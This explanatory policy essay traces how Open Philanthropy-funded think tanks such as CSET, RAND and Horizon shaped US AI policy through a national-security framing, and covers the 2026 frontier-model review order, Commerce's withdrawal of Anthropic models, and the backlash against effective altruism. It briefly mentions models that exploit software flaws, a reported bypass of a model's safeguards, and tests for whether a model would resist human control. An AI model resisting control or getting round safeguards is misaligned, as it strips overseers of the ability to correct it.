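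The case is not conclusive. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute had also asked for the tracking of powerful systems and large pools of computing power, but its demand for a pause got nearly all the attention. Matheny had suggested tracking hardware before the letter appeared, so he did not get the idea from it. Altman, who had never worked for a security think tank, put licensing on the agenda by himself. No study has isolated what the national-security framing contributed, and doing so for 2023 is hard because the same officials encountered ChatGPT, the public warnings and the insiders' advice within a few months.

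Plain language about catastrophe can also lose its meaning when government officials use it. Vice President Kamala Harris discussed AI's "existential threats" at the British summit, but the example Cruz quoted in his letter was the danger of disinformation to democracy.

### After the change of administration

Much of the access disappeared in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and the officials who had worked on it left. White House jobs are short anyway, and Collins, who left after 12 months, put the typical stay at 12 to 24. According to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, most of Biden's leading AI officials went to universities and think tanks, and a few to AI companies.

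Buchanan became an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University. Chhabra still had access, but he now used it for a company, as head of national-security policy at Anthropic. The Washington Examiner obtained his prepared testimony for a Senate subcommittee, in which he argued that the Biden administration had not acted quickly or decisively enough to keep America's lead (*Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*).

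An institution that frames its work in terms of security can keep its access after a change of president, but the new officials still choose the topics. CSET kept receiving invitations from both parties. In 2025 Toner testified at a House hearing on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race", a phrase she had spent years arguing against. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference on Chinese military AI. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also lists a symposium titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

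Ties to career staff may last longer than ties to political appointees. Matheny told Schneider that most of RAND's questions came from civil servants, some of whom had worked on the same problems for 20 years and did not leave when administrations changed.

### Security powers and frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that created a review similar to the one he had abolished. Companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which models the order covers. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

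The security framing influenced the order more than public warnings about extinction did, since the order concerns cyberattacks and puts an intelligence agency in charge of the tests. But the models' own capabilities probably mattered most. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) traces the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of argument inside the administration, with national-security concerns on one side. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* thought an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review, and called even the weaker final order a major win for the administration's "safety contingent".

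Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan had all left the White House, so they did not write this order from the inside. RAND had helped write into Biden's order the idea that the government should know about the most powerful models and their dangers, and that idea may have survived. Officials who had rejected Biden's order could accept a similar measure once it was about hacking.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was apparently prompted by Amazon reporting a way around a model's safeguards, and not based on any agreed test of when a model is too dangerous to release. The Harvard Law Review published an essay arguing that export-control law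 had to be stretched to cover the case. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in 2025.

Commerce's action also owes more to the security framing, but it is a less comfortable example for people who supported that framing to prevent catastrophe. It showed that the government can take a frontier model off the market at short notice, which might be vital if a model were dangerous, and that officials can do this without publishing a standard. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center reported suspicions that this dispute played a part in the export-control decision. Officials can use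 such a power against a company they dislike, so it does little to encourage companies to be open about their models' dangers.

Secrecy makes the results hard to judge. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The order bases the threshold for review on a model's hacking ability, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone in government also tests for signs that a model would resist human control.

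Politicians and company heads now openly discuss the risk of human extinction from AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, as Reason reported in November, and the heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower development. This openness owes more to explicit warnings about extinction than to the national-security framing. The May 2023 statement had made it possible for company heads to mention extinction without embarrassment. But such warnings have so far produced more discussion than legislation in Congress, where the superintelligence bill has not passed. The Commerce Department, by contrast, needed no new law to make Anthropic withdraw its models.

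## Disclosure of motives and the political backlash

As people from CSET and RAND became influential in Washington, journalists and politicians began to ask who had paid for their work and why. In October 2023 Politico published the first of several articles by Brendan Bordelon about Open Philanthropy's network. Critics have since accused Open Philanthropy and its grantees of working secretly, of provoking China and of helping China win. Whether the charge of secrecy is fair depends on what Open Philanthropy and CSET had already disclosed.

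### Hiding a motive and leaving it unstressed

An institution hides a motive if it conceals its donor, gives a false reason for its work or lies when asked. It leaves a motive unstressed if the motive is public but its audience would have to look for it. It translates a motive if it explains the concern in terms the audience already uses.

Suppose a foundation that fears nuclear war pays for army officers to learn Russian. If it sends the money through a language school to conceal its source, it is hiding its motive. If its website explains the grant but the teacher never mentions nuclear war, the motive is disclosed but unstressed. If the teacher tells the officers that good Russian will help them avoid misreading a message from Moscow, she has translated the motive into terms relevant to their work. Unlike disguising the source of the money, the teacher's silence doesn't deceive the officers,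 though an officer who later found the website might feel that somebody should have told him.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its reasons for funding CSET. Its 2019 grant page, which CSET's staff had reviewed, listed accidents, arms races and first strikes among its concerns. CSET also announced Open Philanthropy's 2021 support.

In its explanation of the grant on the grant page, Open Philanthropy mentioned only "some risks" from unintended consequences and deliberate misuse, not extinction or transformative AI. Readers had to follow a link to the funder's blog to learn how large a disaster it had in mind. The page also left out the grant that had paid for Danzig's report.

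CSET said even less about catastrophe. In 2019, Toner said in answer to a direct question that she did not consider human-like AI in her "day job". That would have been deceptive only if she had secretly planned to raise the subject later, and nobody has produced evidence that she had. CSET recast the funder's concern as one about accidents and great-power stability in its papers on those subjects, and mostly did not emphasize it elsewhere.

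### What a reader of CSET's briefs could know

An official who read a CSET brief on chipmaking equipment in 2020 could have identified the centre's main funder within minutes. To learn the funder's reasons, the official would have had to look up the grant and then read blog posts from 2016. Few officials would do that for a short brief, so most of CSET's readers probably did not know that the funder had paid for the work because it feared a global catastrophe.

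The donor's motive hardly mattered for some briefs. CSET's estimate of Chinese research spending, for example, rested on budgets and grant records that a sceptic could check. The motive mattered more for recommendations and the choice of subject. An official who knew it might have asked whether controls on chipmaking equipment were meant to allow more time for safety work, and what would justify lifting them. These questions would have been useful because officials never agreed on the purpose of the 2022 controls.

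Washington's usual standard for disclosing donors' motives is not high. Many think tanks take money from weapons manufacturers or foreign governments, and the more careful ones list their donors without explaining each donor's reasons. They hardly need to, because anyone can guess why a missile manufacturer would support research on missile defence. Open Philanthropy published far more about its reasons than a donor list would show, but people could not guess those reasons from its name. When they heard that a co-founder of Facebook was paying for AI policy work, several critics naturally suspected that he wanted to help the technology industry.

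Private money was already paying for government staff before Open Philanthropy's fellows drew attention. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) discussed an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid the salary of the White House science office's chief of staff. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. Open Philanthropy's methods were therefore not unusual, though that doesn't mean they were right.

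### The Politico series

Bordelon's first article concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and pays them to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's top three lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had recently unveiled plans to license AI, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

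Politico also tied the fellows to a "powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would divert Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. Such influence is harder to establish than the facts about money and jobs. A fellow in a senator's office has a chance to influence a bill, but a list of placements doesn't show what the fellow did there. Rounds, for one, had publicly opposed a pause in AI development that April.

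In her Fortune newsletter, Lazzaro called the influence covert and attributed it to "Silicon Valley forces". She also reported that five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, about 4% as much.

Bordelon followed the story through the winter. In December Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were funding other congressional staff involved in the AI debate, so Open Philanthropy's network was not the only one it covered. It also described RAND's role in Biden's executive order, a role RAND played down, and reported that members of Congress had warned a federal science agency about an AI grant to RAND.

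Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was separate. The New American reported that Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the funder until they could set up their own organisation. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave a fuller answer in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had helped launch CSET, where he noticed that people who understood the technology but had no policy experience were risky to hire, and Horizon was his solution. He said Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of those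 companies.

These replies are more convincing on whether funders instruct fellows than on whether they influence who is selected. A funder doesn't have to tell fellows what to think if the people it supports to choose them are people whose judgement it already trusts. Horizon had other donors, but it would have struggled to replace Good Ventures, which gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year.

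Some evidence also supports Horizon. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and some had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats.

Critics had a stronger case about financial interests than about secret motives. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. That investment cannot explain CSET's first grant, which came two years earlier. But Open Philanthropy's support for Horizon came after the investment, and Horizon's fellows could influence rules that affected Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer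 profit from it personally, but the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

When the newspaper asked Buchanan about his move from CSET to the White House, he answered in national-security terms. He said he had worked his entire career to ensure that the United States, not China, led in AI and that the technology was safe. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

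### Attacks from both sides

The criticism soon divided along political lines. In February 2024 Jacobin accused the Biden administration of an "open-door policy" towards effective altruist think tanks, which it considered hawkish on China. On the right, the Daily Caller News Foundation had earlier retold Politico's story, describing the funder as "left-wing".

Senator Ted Cruz made the story part of a dispute about free speech. In September 2024, two months before the presidential election, he claimed that people who had helped the Biden administration censor social media were now shaping its rules on AI. He gave RAND two weeks to identify everyone there who had worked on Biden's order, and anyone whom another organisation had paid. His letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its money came mainly from Moskovitz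 and Tuna. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic may have contributed to the mistake, but Cruz attributed a commercial motive to the funder when its real motive was publicly known.

Other conservatives made the opposite complaint to Jacobin's. James Erwin, in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, compared the movement to hippies who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons. He said it feared Skynet instead of focusing on practical matters such as supply chains. Neither complaint fits CSET's record. Erwin's underlying objection is more reasonable, because licensing and other oversight could delay American companies while Chinese ones carried on, and someone who feared a catastrophe would sometimes accept that delay.

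In September 2026, after several leading figures in AI called for slower development, the Trump administration joined the attacks on effective altruism. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Pentagon had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media and that Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. David Sacks said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could make the country less competitive. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported on an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

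More accusations followed that autumn. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the Stanford Review, alleged that a network of foundations, research groups and political committees had planned a campaign to win public support for a slowdown. On the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that the movement had given Silicon Valley's elite an excuse for hoarding wealth. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and called on humanists to take the lead.

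An institution that pairs two framings is open to attack from both sides. Critics can find hawkishness towards China in CSET's work on chips, and a fear of extinction and a willingness to slow AI down on its funder's blog. They can treat whichever they dislike as the real purpose and the other as cover. CSET has no easy defence, because pointing to its work on competition to show that it doesn't want to hold America back confirms Jacobin's suspicion, while stressing the danger of catastrophe confirms Erwin's.

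People support export controls for both national-security and catastrophic-risk reasons. The Washington Examiner's article on Horizon attributed many effective altruists' support for the controls to their fear of an AI apocalypse. That is probably true of some of them, and they have said so. But a reader who knew the controls only as a policy against China could easily feel that he had uncovered a hidden agenda.

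The security framing also gave the administration an argument against the people who had funded it. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) pointed out that an administration that considers America's technological lead essential to national security can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Open Philanthropy had chosen security institutions partly to persuade officials that having a lead was not the same as being safe. By 2026 the Pentagon was attacking effective altruism on the grounds that the United States had to stay ahead.

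### What the backlash cost

Nobody appears to have measured officials' trust in CSET before and after the Politico series, but CSET shows little sign of lasting damage. Two years later, it was still getting invitations from both parties, and Horizon was still placing fellows with Republicans. RAND suffered more because it faced the warning about its grant and Cruz's demand for documents. It also had the best-documented role of any think tank in Biden's order, so Republicans had a reason to pursue it whoever its donors were.

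The effect on AI safety as a cause is harder to judge. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggested that opposition to AI had grown since the administration's campaign began. The poll suggests that the attacks had not made the public dismiss the danger, but it cannot show that the campaign backfired, because warnings from company heads might also have raised concern.

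The movement's supporters were also optimistic. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch it, cited The Economist in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) to say that most people familiar with its ideas supported it, though such people are not typical voters. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought the movement was growing again and pointed to attendance at its October conference in New York. He has an interest in saying so.

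Hostility to effective altruism did not stop the government from acting on some of the dangers that concern the movement. In the same month that the Pentagon mocked effective altruism, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a channel for AI incidents, a measure that many effective altruists would want.

The greater harm may be to cooperation between the parties. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that pulling safety into "straightforward partisan frames" was a mistake and that keeping bipartisan support was crucial. Their main donor, Moskovitz, made this difficult because he had pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016 and later gave heavily to Biden. A Republican who distrusted him had a reason to distrust anything he paid for. The security framing probably helped, since a Republican office could take advice on China from CSET without endorsing its donor's politics.

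### Whether openness would have helped

An institution that was open about its focus on risk would still have faced the backlash. In February 2024, Bordelon wrote about groups that lobbied openly on AI safety, under the headline "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp Up Lobbying". Even Humans First, a campaign that appealed to Trump's supporters, drew scrutiny over its origins. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced it to a project set up by the Center for AI Safety and highlighted early money from Open Philanthropy.

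Opponents of regulation also had reasons unrelated to disclosure. Berger and Oehlsen attributed a "new and well-financed opposition" to AI's growing economic importance. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes one example, Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These backers would have opposed strict rules whether CSET had emphasized extinction or supply chains.

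However, openness would have weakened the charge of secrecy. CSET could have stated on its website, and in a line at the front of each report, that its main funder supported the work because it feared a global catastrophe from advanced AI, and that CSET's researchers reached their own conclusions. In 2019 this might have put off a few sceptical readers, but the centre had Georgetown's name and a staff of former officials to reassure the rest. Readers would also not have had to learn the funder's reasons from its critics.
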